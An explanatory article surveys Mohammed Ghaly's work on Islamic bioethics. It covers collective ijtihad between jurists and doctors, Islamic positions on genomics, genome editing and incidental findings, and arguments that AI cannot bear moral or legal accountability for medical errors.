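# Mohammed Ghaly's work on Islamic bioethics, genomics and artificial intelligence

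## Background: how Muslim jurists and doctors came to reason together

Mohammed Ghaly is professor of Islam and biomedical ethics at Hamad Bin Khalifa University in Doha, Qatar, where he heads the Research Center for Islamic Legislation and Ethics (CILE). He studies how Muslim religious scholars and scientists reach moral judgments together. His research first covered medicine and genomics, and more recently artificial intelligence. According to his CILE profile, he earned a bachelor's degree in Islamic studies at Al-Azhar University in Egypt in 1999, then a master's (2002) and a doctorate (2008) at Leiden University in the Netherlands. He taught at Leiden from 2007 until he moved to Doha in 2013. Hamad Bin Khalifa University also lists him as founding editor-in-chief of the *Journal of Islamic Ethics*.

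CILE is part of the university's College of Islamic Studies. It runs seminars where researchers from several disciplines discuss an ethical question from an Islamic perspective. Some seminars lead to books, such as *Islamic Ethics and the Genome Question* (Ghaly, 2019), which collects the papers from a 2017 seminar on genomics.

### The basic terms

Sharia is the religious and ethical system of Islam, derived from the Quran and the Prophet's example (the Sunna). Fiqh, or Islamic jurisprudence, is the discipline in which jurists derive practical rulings from those sources. For instance, a rule of fiqh determines how long after a man's death his widow can bear a child who counts as his.

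A fatwa is a religious scholar's answer to a question about what Islam permits or requires, and a scholar who issues fatwas is a mufti. For example, Shaykh Muhammad Khatir issued a fatwa when an office of the Egyptian health ministry asked whether doctors may treat burns with skin from a dead person.

Ijtihad is a scholar's effort to reach a ruling on a question that the scriptures do not answer directly. Human milk banks raise such a question. In Islam, two children breastfed by the same woman become kin and may not marry each other. No verse settles whether donated milk from a bank has the same effect, so jurists have to work it out through ijtihad.

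A mukallaf is a being answerable to God for its acts. Unlike a healthy adult, a toddler is not answerable for eating during the Ramadan fast. In medical fatwas, scholars mostly take this status (taklif) for granted, but Ghaly lists it among the concepts they may have to reconsider because of research on genes and behaviour.

### Why one jurist was no longer enough

Ghaly (2015), in *Biomedical Scientists as Co-Muftis*, divides ijtihad on a new question into an informative and a normative element. The informative element is an accurate understanding of the facts (*tasawwur sahih*, "correct perception"), which must come before a ruling. The normative element is the ruling itself, which the jurist reaches by applying scripture and juristic method to those facts. Jurists of all periods agree almost unanimously that they may ask outsiders, such as doctors or astronomers, for help with the facts,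 but they have traditionally kept the ruling for themselves.

Ghaly's main illustration is the maximum length of pregnancy. In fiqh, this limit affects whether a dead or divorced husband counts as the father, when a pregnant divorcee may remarry, and how long she receives maintenance. Premodern jurists took their facts from the medicine of their day. The physician Avicenna (d. 1037) had reported, on the word of someone he trusted, that a woman gave birth after four years to a child who already had teeth, and prominent scholars quoted him for centuries. The Hanafi school of law set the maximum at two years, and opinions in the other Sunni schools ran to five years or more. When some jurists proposed nine months, the twelfth-century scholar Ibn al-Arabi dismissed them as lax.

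European doctors in Tunisia held that such pregnancies were impossible. In 1910 a Tunisian asked the reformist scholar Rashid Rida and Rida's friend, the physician Muhammad Tawfiq Sidqi, what this meant for the credibility of the old jurists. In his fatwa, Rida refused to take the old limits at face value. He would not dismiss a conclusion that doctors of every religion had reached in different countries, using X-rays and experiments. He also warned that clinging to outdated claims would let outsiders discredit Sharia and make Muslims who studied medicine doubt its divine origin.

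By 1937, both sides of the debate over whether pregnancies could last very long were arguing from medicine. The Moroccan scholar Muhammad al-Hajwi still defended the idea on Tunisian radio that year, but he cited European medical journals to support it.

Abd al-Rahman al-Sa'di (d. 1955), a scholar from the Najd region of Arabia, followed the same order of reasoning in his fatwa on organ transplants, which Ghaly quotes at length. Al-Sa'di wrote that a jurist must fully understand a new procedure before applying the scriptural texts to it. His ruling on transplants therefore depended on medical judgement. He supported the operation as a genuine benefit if highly skilled physicians agreed that it would not harm the donor, and if another person gained from it. Like Rida, he was also answering critics, in his case atheists who told people that Islam could not keep up with modern developments.

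In both fatwas, a single jurist rules and the doctor only advises. This arrangement became harder to sustain as medicine grew. The older medicine had Greek roots but had long been part of Arabic scholarship, so jurists could read it. Averroes, in the twelfth century, wrote both a compendium of law and a medical encyclopaedia. The new medicine was published mostly in English and divided into ever narrower specialities, so contemporary jurists, who had trained in Arabic and the religious sciences, could not follow it. Ghaly knows this from his own schooling in the Al-Azhar system of the 1980s and 1990s, where pupils bound for the Sharia faculty took a literary track with almost no science relevant to modern medicine. A jurist with this training needs more than an occasional answer from a doctor, because he cannot tell which questions to ask.

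### The standing bodies

The remedy was collective ijtihad, in which religious scholars work as a group with scientists or other specialists. Doctors wanted it too, and Muslim medical bodies in South Africa and Jeddah sent the influential jurist Yusuf al-Qaradawi questions on about seventeen bioethical issues. Three transnational institutions gave the practice a regular form: the Islamic Fiqh Academy in Mecca (founded in 1977), the International Islamic Fiqh Academy (IIFA) in Jeddah (1981) and the Islamic Organization for Medical Sciences (IOMS) in Kuwait (1984). The IOMS deals exclusively with bioethics, while the two academies address it only occasionally.

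An IOMS seminar in the 1980s returned to the question of how long a pregnancy can last. The Jordanian scholar Umar al-Ashqar presented a paper that listed premodern opinions allowing seven years or more and cited no medical evidence. The gynaecologist Nabiha al-Jayyar then spoke under the same title and reported that pregnancies beyond 42 weeks hardly ever produce a viable child. The seminar settled on a maximum of 330 days, almost entirely on medical grounds. The participants reasoned that the placenta can feed the fetus for 42 weeks and added five more weeks for rare cases. When al-Ashqar republished his paper about two decades later, he added a section on the doctors' findings and called people who believed in pregnancies of several years clearly mistaken.

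Such resolutions are not binding. Most scholars do not count them as the consensus (*ijma*) that would settle a question, though they consider a group less prone to error than an individual. Individual scholars therefore continue to practise ijtihad, and their opinions are sometimes accepted later. For example, the IIFA declined to endorse al-Qaradawi's opinion on milk banks in 1985, but the European Council for Fatwa and Research adopted it in 2004.

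### Informants or co-muftis?

Ghaly argues in his 2015 article that the scientists at the meetings became "co-muftis", who share in making the ruling. Formally, doctors were only supposed to inform the jurists, who would then rule.

Doctors had influence before any discussion began because they largely chose the topics. The president of the Islamic Organization for Medical Sciences (IOMS) and his deputy were both biomedical specialists. After the announcement of Dolly the cloned sheep in 1997, doctors put human cloning on the agenda, although many jurists consider it a waste of time to rule on problems that do not yet exist.

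Even when doctors supplied only facts, those facts could reverse a ruling. At an IOMS seminar on transplantation in October 1989, the Jordanian scholar Muhammad al-Ashqar argued that a transplanted testicle belongs to the recipient, so any resulting children are his and the operation is permissible. About ten scientists explained to him that the sperm-producing cells form during the donor's own fetal life and go on producing the donor's sperm, even if a surgeon empties the testicle first. Al-Ashqar withdrew his opinion in a postscript, and the IOMS and later the IIFA took the opposite position. The biological facts changed the conclusion, while the norm against mixing lineages stayed the same and no one disputed his reading of scripture.

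Ghaly's evidence for the stronger claim comes mainly from a 1985 IOMS seminar on the beginning and end of human life. At the seminar, the neurologist Mukhtar al-Mahdi reinterpreted a saying of the Prophet that describes three forty-day stages before God breathes the soul into the fetus. Jurists had counted the stages one after another, for a total of 120 days. Al-Mahdi used a variant wording to argue that the stages overlap, and put the breathing in of the soul at 84 days, which matched a turning point he saw in fetal development. None of the scholars present could recall a jurist who had read the text that way, but none criticised him for it. Doctors also made up five of the ten members of the drafting committee. Al-Qaradawi, who chaired the final debate, complained about two of the doctors: "For three days now, they have been trying to force their opinion."

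Some jurists objected on principle. At the same seminar, the Yemeni scholar Abd al-Qadir al-Ammari asked the doctors to leave Quranic verses and Prophetic traditions to those who had studied them. Ahmad al-Duwayhi, a Saudi specialist in the principles of jurisprudence, later wrote that scientists may establish the facts but are not qualified to issue a fatwa, and that too many lay Muslims already ask their doctor what Islam requires. The Egyptian physician Isam al-Shirbini answered that neither group could examine such questions alone, and that "we are not only physicians but also Muslim physicians", with a right to scrutinise rulings and the evidence behind them. Muhammad Na'im Yasin, a Jordanian jurist, proposed a compromise in which everyone could discuss everything, but each group would keep to its own field at the drafting stage.

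In *Muslim Jurists' Contribution to Islamic Bioethics*, an essay for Contending Modernities, Ghaly set out a deeper difficulty with limiting doctors to supplying information. Biomedical information often contains value judgments. A jurist dates the start of human life by ensoulment, which no instrument can detect, while a biologist needs a measurable criterion. Anyone who "explains the facts" about when life begins has already assumed which kind of criterion should settle the question.

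Sharing the ruling raises its own problem of competence. Ghaly reports complaints from jurists and scientists alike that the circle of participating doctors has hardly changed since the 1980s, and that most of them know genetics only from reading scattered articles. A jurist who practises ijtihad has to produce original knowledge, and the critics say scientists who want to be partners in it should do the same in their own field.

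The label "co-mufti" also fits some institutions better than others. The IOMS lets scientists draft and adopt the final recommendations. At the fiqh academies, doctors join the discussion but only the religious scholars attend the session that votes, according to the physician Muhammad Ali al-Bar, a regular participant. Ghaly's most striking examples come from the IOMS, while at the academies doctors have influence more than authority.

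### Religion and the "common morality"

Western bioethics developed in nearly the opposite direction. Theologians helped to found the field, but its language grew secular from the mid-twentieth century. Tom Beauchamp and James Childress, who wrote its best-known textbook, distinguish "common morality", the norms that all morally serious people share and that can apply to everyone, from "particular moralities", including religious ones, which apply only to their adherents. They place their four principles (autonomy, beneficence, nonmaleficence and justice) in the common morality.

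Ghaly disputes this division, and in 2024 the dispute became public. He chaired the 17th World Congress of Bioethics in Doha, the first held in the Arab world, under the theme "Religion, Culture, and Global Bioethics". Opponents of the location argued that Qatar's position on human rights, particularly those of sexual and gender minorities, was incompatible with real inclusivity. Supporters replied that a global field has to meet outside its usual places. Ghaly co-wrote *Proposed Principles for International Bioethics Conferencing* (2024), which called for conferences to be "anti-discriminatory, global, and inclusive". The theme also met resistance.

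He and five colleagues then made the general case in *Religion Welcome Here* (Jecker, Atuire and colleagues 2024), which appeared in a journal issue in June 2025. They defend a "pluriversal" approach, in which people with deeply different worldviews coexist as long as they do not harm people or destroy other worlds. Five constraints govern how these people deal with one another: civility, change from within, justice, non-domination and tolerance.

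They argue that fairness requires bioethicists to treat one another as equally rational until shown otherwise, and that a rule against religious reasons makes secular scholars the judges of what counts as bioethics. They add that the supposedly neutral principles come from a particular tradition; the Confucian bioethicist Ruiping Fan calls them "an abridged version of Modern Western liberal ethical norms". In their view, bioethicists who want to work on global problems also cannot ignore how most people reason. In a Gallup International poll, 62 per cent of respondents described themselves as religious, and in 2017 more than eighty countries officially favoured a religion. They also object that requiring believers to translate their reasons into neutral language makes them leave out what motivates them.

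The chief opposing view is based on public reason, the idea that arguments for common rules must start from premises anyone could accept. Udo Schüklenk, editor of *Developing World Bioethics*, announced in 2018 that the journal would significantly limit exclusively religious contributions, arguing that they depend on unobservable supernatural powers. Jecker and colleagues reply that this misdescribes much religious thought, including natural theology, which argues without appealing to revelation. Their defence suits Catholic philosophers better than a jurist whose reasoning starts from the Quran.

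Spitale, Germani and colleagues (2025) argue in *On Religious Influence in Bioethics* that secular ethics can accept any religious insight that survives public reasoning, but a religious ethics cannot accept claims that contradict its doctrine. They also criticize the five constraints, working mainly from the version that the philosopher Nancy Jecker, lead author of *Religion Welcome Here*, had presented in Doha. They argue that if the constraints are read mildly, they are truisms that secular pluralists already accept, and if they are read strongly, they conflict with one another. For example, they ask whether a tolerant bioethics must tolerate a doctrine that subordinates women. They propose human rights as common ground instead.

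The no-harm condition does not remove the collision, because somebody still has to decide what counts as harm. The six authors do set some limits. Their short version for The Hastings Center, *Why Bioethics Should Welcome Religion*, condemns excluding LGBTQ+ people from conferences as well as excluding believers. But a reader commented below it that this kind of condition brings universalism in "through the back door", and it is hard to see how it could avoid doing so.

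Lederman (2025) complains more narrowly, in *Justice Before Pluriversality*, that Jecker and colleagues never define a "religious contribution". He compares articles they cite as examples. One, which he co-wrote, uses Islamic texts to enrich an argument that doesn't depend on them. Another rests on Jewish sources alone, so its argument would fail if it misread them. Collective ijtihad is mostly of this second kind, since al-Mahdi's 84 days, for example, depend on one variant of one saying. This is not a defect when the audience is Muslims who want to know what their religion requires of them. Spitale and colleagues object most strongly when such conclusions are meant to apply to outsiders or to dissenters within the faith. Such conclusions can affect both groups in a country like Qatar, whose constitution names Sharia as the main source of legislation.

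## Genomics: the seminar, the book and incidental findings

Genomics is the study of all of an organism's DNA, rather than one gene at a time. The field took off in 1990, when scientists began the Human Genome Project, an international effort to read the complete human sequence. The project's leaders spent five per cent of the budget on a programme about ethical, legal and social implications. Ghaly found that this programme was mostly secular and offered little to people who wanted to know what their religion required. Muslim scholars and scientists held their own discussions through collective ijtihad.

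### Twenty years of meetings

Ghaly reviews these discussions in the second chapter of *Islamic Ethics and the Genome Question*. The main meetings up to 2013 were:

| Date | Who met | Result |
|---|---|---|
| February 1993 | Faculty of Science, University of Qatar | Participants told Muslims not to be "idle by-standers" and asked rich Islamic countries to fund genome research |
| October 1998 | IOMS | Participants called reading the genome a collective duty and urged Muslim countries to open research centres |
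| November 1998 | IIFA | Members discussed the IOMS recommendations but postponed a decision |
| January 2002 | Islamic Fiqh Academy, Mecca | In a session on DNA fingerprinting, members ruled that nobody may trade in the human genome |
| May 2002 | United Arab Emirates University | Speakers compared Sharia and state law on genetic engineering; the papers fill four volumes |
| February 2006 | IOMS, with secular and non-Muslim speakers | Participants restated parts of the 1998 text as a declaration of principles |
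| November 2007 | Centre for Arab Genomic Studies, Dubai | Participants called for national committees to write codes of research ethics |
| 2012–2013 | IIFA, partly with the IOMS | Members postponed again in 2012, then endorsed the 1998 recommendations with few changes in November 2013 |

The 1998 symposium mattered most, because later meetings kept returning to its papers. Communication was poor at first. The Syrian scientist Hani Rizq lectured for about an hour. The physician Muhammad Ali al-Bar recalled that the jurists then said, "Translate to us what he said. We did not understand anything." The organisers brought forward a talk by another physician, Hassan Hathout, who was good at explaining, and several jurists praised him for it.

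The scientists also contradicted one another, for instance on the number of human genes. Some contradictions were unavoidable while the Human Genome Project was unfinished, but several speakers on genetics were not geneticists. Al-Bar was an internist, Hathout a gynaecologist and Ahmad al-Jundi, of the IOMS, a pharmacist. According to Ghaly, later meetings hardly updated the material, even after the project ended. The text that the IIFA endorsed in 2013 therefore rests largely on the science of the 1990s, even though the method requires correct perception before a ruling.

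Many of the jurists also wanted conclusive information before they would commit themselves, which Ghaly thinks science cannot supply. Doctors usually decide on probabilities. He suggests that religious scholars study some philosophy of science and medicine.

### Precaution and embrace

In these debates Ghaly finds two approaches, which he calls "precaution-inclined" and "embracement-inclined". The Kuwaiti scholar Ajil al-Nashmi made the fullest case for precaution in 1998. He held that genomic technologies are forbidden until someone gives strong reasons for an exception. This reverses the usual presumption in fiqh that people may use what God created unless there is a reason to forbid it.

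Al-Nashmi justified the reversal by appealing to the five higher objectives of Sharia: protecting religion, life, intellect, offspring and property. Work on the genome affects offspring, an area where jurists are especially cautious. He gave the benefits of the Human Genome Project less than a page and the harms of genomics and gene therapy about ten. The harms included patients developing cancer, employers or future spouses rejecting people for their genes, and insurers obtaining private data. His one exception was gene therapy on body cells, which counts as medical treatment and so protects life.

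Much of this came from distrust. Al-Nashmi believed that the Western institutions leading the field had no religious guidance and followed material interests. He also thought Muslim countries were too weak to influence the research, so their jurists could only prepare for the worst. Other participants recalled that nuclear research had produced the atomic bomb. The Egyptian scholar Muhammad Ra'fat Uthman wanted Muslim scientists to stay out of the field until researchers in the West had shown the products were safe.

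Hathout, an Egyptian who lived in the United States, presented genomics as the latest step in humanity's effort to know itself. He cited the Quranic instruction to travel the earth and see how God originated creation. The Syrian jurist Abd al-Sattar Abu Ghudda made the legal argument. He kept the ordinary presumption that things are permitted and pointed out that almost nothing in this life is purely beneficial, so a jurist always has to weigh benefit against harm. He ranked the expected benefits of genomics as necessities, the highest class, and thought rules could contain the harms.

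Supporters of this approach considered genomics a collective duty (*fard kifaya*), not merely permissible. Such a duty falls on the Muslim community as a whole, and enough of its members must take it up. They reasoned that under Islam believers should seek beneficial knowledge, that medicine is already a collective duty, and that countries without the technology would depend on those that had it. The Tunisian scholar Nur al-Din al-Khadimi even called it a personal duty for political leaders and scientists who were able to contribute.

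Both sides wanted jurists to judge each application separately, worried about research cut off from religious values, and asked for conditions based on Sharia. But the conditions stayed vague. The 1998 recommendations run to about 1,230 words and mention compliance with Sharia about ten times, but seldom explain what it involves.

Ghaly also traces each approach to a theology. Al-Nashmi stressed God's omnipotence and said that Western scientists had succeeded only because God enabled them, as a test. Hathout stressed God's justice and said that people who used the intellect God gave them made discoveries while others fell behind. The link between theology and ruling looks weaker than Ghaly suggests, because at the symposium the Saudi gynaecologist Abdullah Basalama started from al-Nashmi's premise and reached the opposite conclusion. He said that if nothing happens without God's will, there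 is no need to fear for the fate of humanity.

The second approach prevailed, first in the discussions. The Syrian scholar Muhammad Rawwas Qal'aji found Abu Ghudda more convincing than al-Nashmi, and Ahmad al-Kurdi, also Syrian, objected that many of the harms al-Nashmi described were avoidable. Uthman changed his mind during the symposium, and in a 2009 book he dismissed the fear of genetic discrimination as unjustified. The final recommendations followed Hathout and Abu Ghudda, and the precautionary side's influence showed mainly in the repeated warnings about Sharia.

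In December 2013, a month after the IIFA's endorsement, Qatar and Saudi Arabia announced national genome projects. Ghaly, Sadoun and colleagues (2016) describe both in *Genomics in the Gulf Region and Islamic Ethics*, a policy report for the World Innovation Summit for Health (WISH), a Qatar Foundation initiative. The Qatar programme's pilot phase, which began in September 2015, aimed to sequence the genomes of 3,000 apparently healthy volunteers, about one per cent of the Qatari population. In Saudi Arabia, severe inherited diseases affect eight per cent of births.

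Figures like that suggest governments had their own reasons. Gulf states pay for most treatment of genetic disease, so they save money if research reduces it, and Ghaly mentions a widespread wish to revive the golden age of science in Islamic civilisation. The scholars' influence is easier to see in how the projects operate. For example, the designers of the Saudi Biobank, which stores samples for research, wrote its governance document to respect Islamic values as well as Saudi law and international guidelines.

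### From whether to how

Once the projects existed, the question of whether Muslims should take part in genomics became less urgent, and geneticists in Doha began asking Ghaly how to handle particular problems. The Qatar National Research Fund paid for a project called "Indigenizing Genomics in the Gulf Region", with Ghaly as lead investigator. The title reflects a view he and his co-authors set out in the WISH report, that the religion, culture, economy and politics of a place always affect how people there receive a technology.

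The project's main event was a seminar that CILE held in Doha from 3 to 5 April 2017. The organisers published a call for papers in English and Arabic, with a background paper whose questions included what makes people distinctively human and what genomics means for free will. A committee chose some of the submissions, and CILE invited other speakers directly to cover missing topics. Translators put every paper into the other language, and interpreters worked through all three days. Ghaly considers this important because the language an author writes in largely determines which sources they consult and which questions they put first.

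Participants from outside the Islamic tradition wrote responses to the Islamic papers, and the Muslim participants responded to theirs. The authors then revised their papers, and some wrote new ones to fill gaps the discussion had exposed. CILE reviewed the papers internally, and the publisher, Brill, put them through peer review. Twelve chapters, three of them in Arabic, appeared in November 2018 as *Islamic Ethics and the Genome Question*, which is dated 2019. The non-Muslim contributors include the Dutch philosopher Hub Zwart and Trevor Stammers, a British doctor who writes on genome editing from a Christian point of view.

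Unlike the IOMS symposia, the seminar produced a collection of signed arguments and no common text.

### Why fiqh is not enough

Ghaly uses the term "Genome Question" for all the ethical and philosophical questions that genomics raises. Jurists can say whether a couple may take a genetic test before marriage, but people also want to know whether the genome has anything to do with the soul, or whether human nature is fixed or open to improvement. Ghaly keeps fiqh at the centre of Islamic ethics but argues that it cannot settle such questions alone. He wants theology, philosophy, Sufism and Quranic exegesis alongside it, as well as social science, since a moral judgment must take account of how people live. Abdulaziz Sachedina, who reviewed the volume in 2021 and again in 2022, had argued in 2008 that Islamic bioethics must go beyond the law.

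The chapter by Aasim Padela, an American physician and bioethicist, shows the difference this makes. He surveyed Western writing on genetics and found three underlying pictures of the human being: a store of data, an organism that reproduces, and a biological entity that is still evolving. Each picture affects bioethicists' conclusions. Someone who thinks of a person as a store of data, for instance, will naturally worry most about who may read that data. Padela complains that religious scholars count the benefits and harms of each technology without examining these pictures. This fairly describes the dispute between al-Nashmi and Abu Ghudda, who disagreed far more about the size of the harms than about what a human being is.

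Ghaly admits that his own volume falls short of the programme. It has no chapter on Sufism, because he found no specialist in Sufism who was interested in genomics. It also has no chapter by social scientists, partly because genomics was so new to the Muslim world that there was no "social reality" to study. The second reason is weaker. By 2016 more than 5,000 people, most of them Qataris, had volunteered for the Qatar Biobank and even more were on the waiting list, so researchers could have asked them why they volunteered.

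### Editing the genome

Disagreement about human nature has practical consequences for genome editing, in which scientists change DNA at chosen points. *Islamic Ethical Perspectives on Human Genome Editing* (Ghaly, 2019), an essay for an American policy magazine, relies mostly on older debates about gene therapy because the scholars had said little about editing itself. Ghaly finds that their answer depends on which cells scientists edit and for what purpose.

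Editing body cells affects only the patient. Scholars generally accept it for research and treatment if the patient consents and the expected benefit justifies the risk. In Islam, God owns the body and the person holds it in trust, so the person may make decisions about it but may not expose it to needless danger. Because editing is so new, some scholars would therefore allow it only where other treatments fail.

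Editing germline cells (eggs, sperm or early embryos) also affects descendants. Most scholars do not object to it in principle and allow it in research and on animals, but they want a temporary halt to its use in patients until it is safe and effective. The moral status of the embryo, which dominates much of the Western debate, hardly troubles them, since most hold that an embryo outside the womb does not yet have the status of a human being. They are much stricter about lineage, and forbid any treatment that uses a third person's egg or sperm, however safe it is.

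They also see little difficulty in future generations being unable to consent, because parents may decide for their children as guardians. Ghaly disagrees, arguing that guardianship covers a couple's own children but a germline change may affect many generations after them.

Whether scholars accept enhancement, such as making healthy people taller or more intelligent, depends on how they see human nature. Some see it as improvable and regard the new knowledge as a gift from God. Others cite the verse "Surely, We created man in the best of molds" and conclude that doctors may only restore health. The IOMS and both fiqh academies took the second position. The verse does not obviously settle the matter. In the 2019 volume, the Algerian scholar Saadia Bendenia defends the first view by citing the Quran's description of earlier generations as bigger and stronger than people are now.

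Ghaly expected Gulf states to adopt permissive rules, especially for work on body cells and for germline research. He ended the essay by advising scientists and entrepreneurs to seek collaborators in the Muslim world, so he writes on this subject as an advocate as well as an observer.

### What must the patient be told?

An incidental finding is a test result that nobody was looking for. Hospitals and biobanks with sequencing machines produce such findings regularly, but the scholars' meetings had hardly discussed them. Ghaly and colleagues made the first recommendations in the WISH report, and Ghaly (2024) gave a fuller answer in *Islamic Ethics and Incidental Findings*.

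He uses a five-category scale that Muslim scholars have applied to human acts since about the eleventh century. Obligatory acts earn praise when done and blame when omitted. Recommended acts earn praise but are not required, and permissible acts earn neither praise nor blame. Reprehensible acts are those God discourages without forbidding, and prohibited acts earn blame. The scale applies only to a mukallaf, a person accountable under Islamic law, so here it measures what the doctor or researcher owes before God.

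A hospital that sequences a man's genome to explain his hearing loss might also discover a variant for malignant hyperthermia, a severe and sometimes fatal reaction to certain anaesthetics. According to Ghaly, the doctor must warn the man before the test that unexpected results may appear. God's permission for the test is not enough. The man is the trustee of his body, so he must also consent, and he cannot give informed consent to something nobody mentioned.

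After the test, the doctor must tell the patient about the variant, because Islam obliges anyone who can save a life to do so. This obligation weighs more heavily on people with specialist knowledge. For Ghaly, the duty to tell applies if the finding is scientifically valid and clinically significant and allows a life-saving response, and if telling the patient would not endanger the doctor's own life. A doctor who stays silent when both conditions are met commits a sin.

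Ghaly leaves less room for a right not to know, which secular bioethicists often defend. He holds that a research project may exclude people who refuse to hear life-saving results, and that a hospital should refer a patient to an ethics board if he refuses to hear them. This follows from his view of autonomy, in which a believer has the right to decide about his body only within what God permits. It is less clear how a doctor should treat a patient who does not share this belief, and referring him to a board only postpones that question.

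Disclosure is recommended for results that are useful but less urgent. Ghaly's example is the list of genes that the American College of Medical Genetics and Genomics advises laboratories to report. The College revises the list as knowledge grows, so a finding can move from one category to another. For instance, it added *TTR* after new evidence linked the gene to treatable heart failure. Telling someone that his DNA does not match his supposed tribe is reprehensible.

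Paternity is the hardest case. A recessive disorder normally appears in a child only if both parents pass on a faulty copy of the gene. If the mother of an affected child carries one but her husband does not, he is probably not the biological father. Ghaly holds that the doctor is prohibited from telling him.

His legal argument depends on *nasab*, the lineage that Islam recognises. Most jurists base it on marriage rather than biology, citing the Prophet's saying "The child belongs to wedlock". A husband who denies that a child is his must go before a judge and swear four times that he is telling the truth, then call God's curse on himself if he is lying. His wife can clear herself with matching oaths. Most jurists refuse to let a DNA test replace this procedure, so the finding cannot by itself change who the child's father is in religious law. Ghaly concludes that revealing it would only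 do harm.

He adds ethical reasons against disclosure. A doctor has a duty of confidentiality and, unlike a judge, has no dispute to settle. Disclosure may break up the family, damage the children's chances of marriage and put the mother's life at risk. It may also wrong her, because the result does not prove adultery. She may have been raped, or a fertility clinic may have made a mistake. Even if she did commit adultery, Islam encourages believers to conceal one another's private sins. Muhammad Na'im Yasin, the jurist behind the 1985 drafting compromise, reached the same conclusion in 2019.

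Ayman Salih, a professor at Qatar University, argued in 2020 that disclosure is obligatory. Secular authors who favour disclosure appeal to the autonomy of the child and the presumed father, and to the trust that doctors lose when they decide what is best for a family. Ghaly's legal argument does not fully answer them. He shows that the finding does not change the child's status, but only the husband has the right to begin the procedure of oaths, and if doctors stay silent, he lacks a fact that might lead him to do so. Silence can also mislead the couple about the risk for their next child, which depends on whether the husband carries the gene.

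The evidence on harm is also limited. Ghaly cites research on people who learned that a parent was not their biological parent. Most reported grief, anger or a sense of betrayal, though some felt relief. The participants were of European descent, and he acknowledges that comparable data on Muslim communities do not exist.

To reduce the conflict, the WISH report suggests that hospitals and research projects state at the outset that they will not share findings about paternity, and design their tests to avoid discovering them where possible. A husband who agrees to these terms has at least not been deceived, although he may not realise what he is giving up.

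Qatar's Ministry of Public Health has since asked Ghaly to draft a national policy on genomics and Islamic ethics. He published the draft as an appendix to the 2024 book, while the ministry and other Qatari institutions were still reviewing it.

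## AI in medicine: who is accountable for an error

Precision medicine fits treatment to a patient's genes and other personal data, and doctors use AI to help interpret those data. From June 2021 to June 2024, Hamad Bin Khalifa University (HBKU) ran a project on regulating AI in this field. Barry Solaiman, a health law scholar, led the project, and Ghaly was one of two other principal investigators. In the project summary, *Artificial Intelligence for Precision Medicine & Health Technologies*, the team promised a code of practice, guidelines and a process for certifying research.

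*From Bench to Bedside* (Solaiman, 2025) describes guidelines published that year, a voluntary checklist of about fifty pages for researchers who develop AI for healthcare. Qatar's Ministry of Public Health advised the team, which also built a mock certification website but did not settle whether certification was the best way to apply the checklist. Islamic bioethics contributed to the principle of accountability, which holds people responsible rather than machines.

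Ghaly argued for that principle in two publications. His chapter *Islamic ethico-legal perspectives on medical accountability in the age of artificial intelligence* (2024), written for specialists in law and religion, appeared in July in Solaiman and Cohen's *Research Handbook on Health, AI and the Law*. In November, Ghaly, El Akoum and colleagues (2024) presented the same analysis to policymakers at the WISH summit in Doha, in *AI and Healthcare Ethics*.

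Ghaly wrote the WISH report with Maha El Akoum of WISH. The cover also names four people who commented on the draft: Solaiman, Marwa Qaraqe of HBKU, Mitchell Stotland of the Doha hospital Sidra Medicine, and Sanjay Chawla of the Qatar Computing Research Institute. No assembly of jurists debated the text. For the Islamic analysis, Ghaly and El Akoum used classical works of fiqh and the modern discussions at the IOMS and the IIFA, along with theology, philosophy and books on professional ethics. Their account of AI comes from medical research and secular bioethics, including guidance from the World Health Organization.

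### God, the patient and the physician

In this framework a physician is accountable in two ways. She answers to God in the hereafter for sin (*ithm*), and she bears liability (*daman*) in this world for harm to the patient. Ghaly and colleagues work out both by examining how God, the patient and the physician each relate to the body.

Because the body belongs to God, harming it is a sin even if the person agrees. Medical treatment is still permitted, so a surgeon may amputate a limb and a dentist may pull a tooth. In support, jurists cite sayings of the Prophet such as "For every disease, there is a cure." AI does not change this permission, which depends on the intervention rather than the tools used. A doctor may use software to plan an operation, but euthanasia and human cloning remain forbidden whatever tools she uses.

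Most jurists require the consent of the patient, who is the body's trustee, except in emergencies or when public health is at risk. A minority would let a competent physician treat a disease without consent, because healing is a noble act that lets the patient return to worship and worldly affairs. Treatment is also a contract, and in Islamic law a contract may be invalid if the service is too uncertain (*gharar*) or unknown (*jahala*). Ghaly and his co-authors conclude that patients should know when a doctor uses AI.

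The physician must be competent, which now includes having a medical degree, a state licence and skill with one's instruments. The physician must also intend to provide care or some other benefit that religion permits. A doctor who orders needless X-rays for money lacks this intention, as does one who exaggerates what an AI tool can do in order to charge more. The report compares such exaggeration to the quackery of earlier centuries.

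A person can sin without being liable for the act. Suppose a man asks a surgeon to remove a healthy organ so that he can avoid military service. The jurists agree that the surgeon sins by doing so. Most hold that she is not liable, because the patient consented, but a minority hold her liable because God did not permit the operation. Others would excuse her from liability for removing an organ but not for ending a life.

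Ghaly and colleagues apply this dispute to a patient who accepts an AI tool that might kill him or damage an organ, and suggest that his permission counts in the physician's favour. The comparison is loose because the man avoiding the army wants the injury itself, whereas the patient wants to get well and accepts a risk.

### Why a machine cannot be accountable

The argument that AI cannot answer for an error has three premises:

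1. Only a mukallaf is religiously accountable. Mainstream scholars, some of whom claim a consensus, put humans, angels and jinn (supernatural spirits) in this category. They exclude animals, plants and objects, even those that behave somewhat rationally.
2. The mental capacity that makes a being accountable is a gift from God, and nobody can acquire it as a skill. Ghaly takes this from al-Zarkashi (d. 1392), who wrote on the theory of Islamic law.
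3. A machine can reproduce some human functions, but it lacks this gift.

If al-Zarkashi is right, no improvement in performance can make a machine accountable. A program that found more tumours than any radiologist would only be more skilled. The third premise needs more support than it gets. If God gives the capacity, a theologian needs a reason to think that God has not given it to a machine. Ghaly and colleagues rely on the traditional list of accountable beings, which scholars drew up long before computers existed. They do not need to decide here whether a robot could have a soul or moral standing.

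A reader who rejects the second premise can still accept, for practical reasons, that a human being should bear the responsibility. An AI system has no money to compensate a patient, and if courts blamed the system, its developers would have less reason to test it carefully. The secular part of the report reaches the same conclusion. These practical reasons would weaken if, for instance, a law required every medical AI system to carry its own insurance, but al-Zarkashi's reason would still apply.

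The argument also supports a conclusion about sin better than one about liability. Ghaly would hold a hospital or a licensing authority liable, though an institution is not a mukallaf either. So something God will never judge can still owe compensation. The relevant difference may be that an institution consists of people who are mukallaf, but the report does not make that argument.

### A missed tumour

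In an interview for BMJ Future Health's *The world can learn from Qatar* (2026), Solaiman discussed who is responsible when a doctor uses an AI tool, the tool misses something, and a patient is harmed. In most health systems today, he said, the doctor and the hospital are responsible. He doubts that this can last if employers require doctors to use AI.

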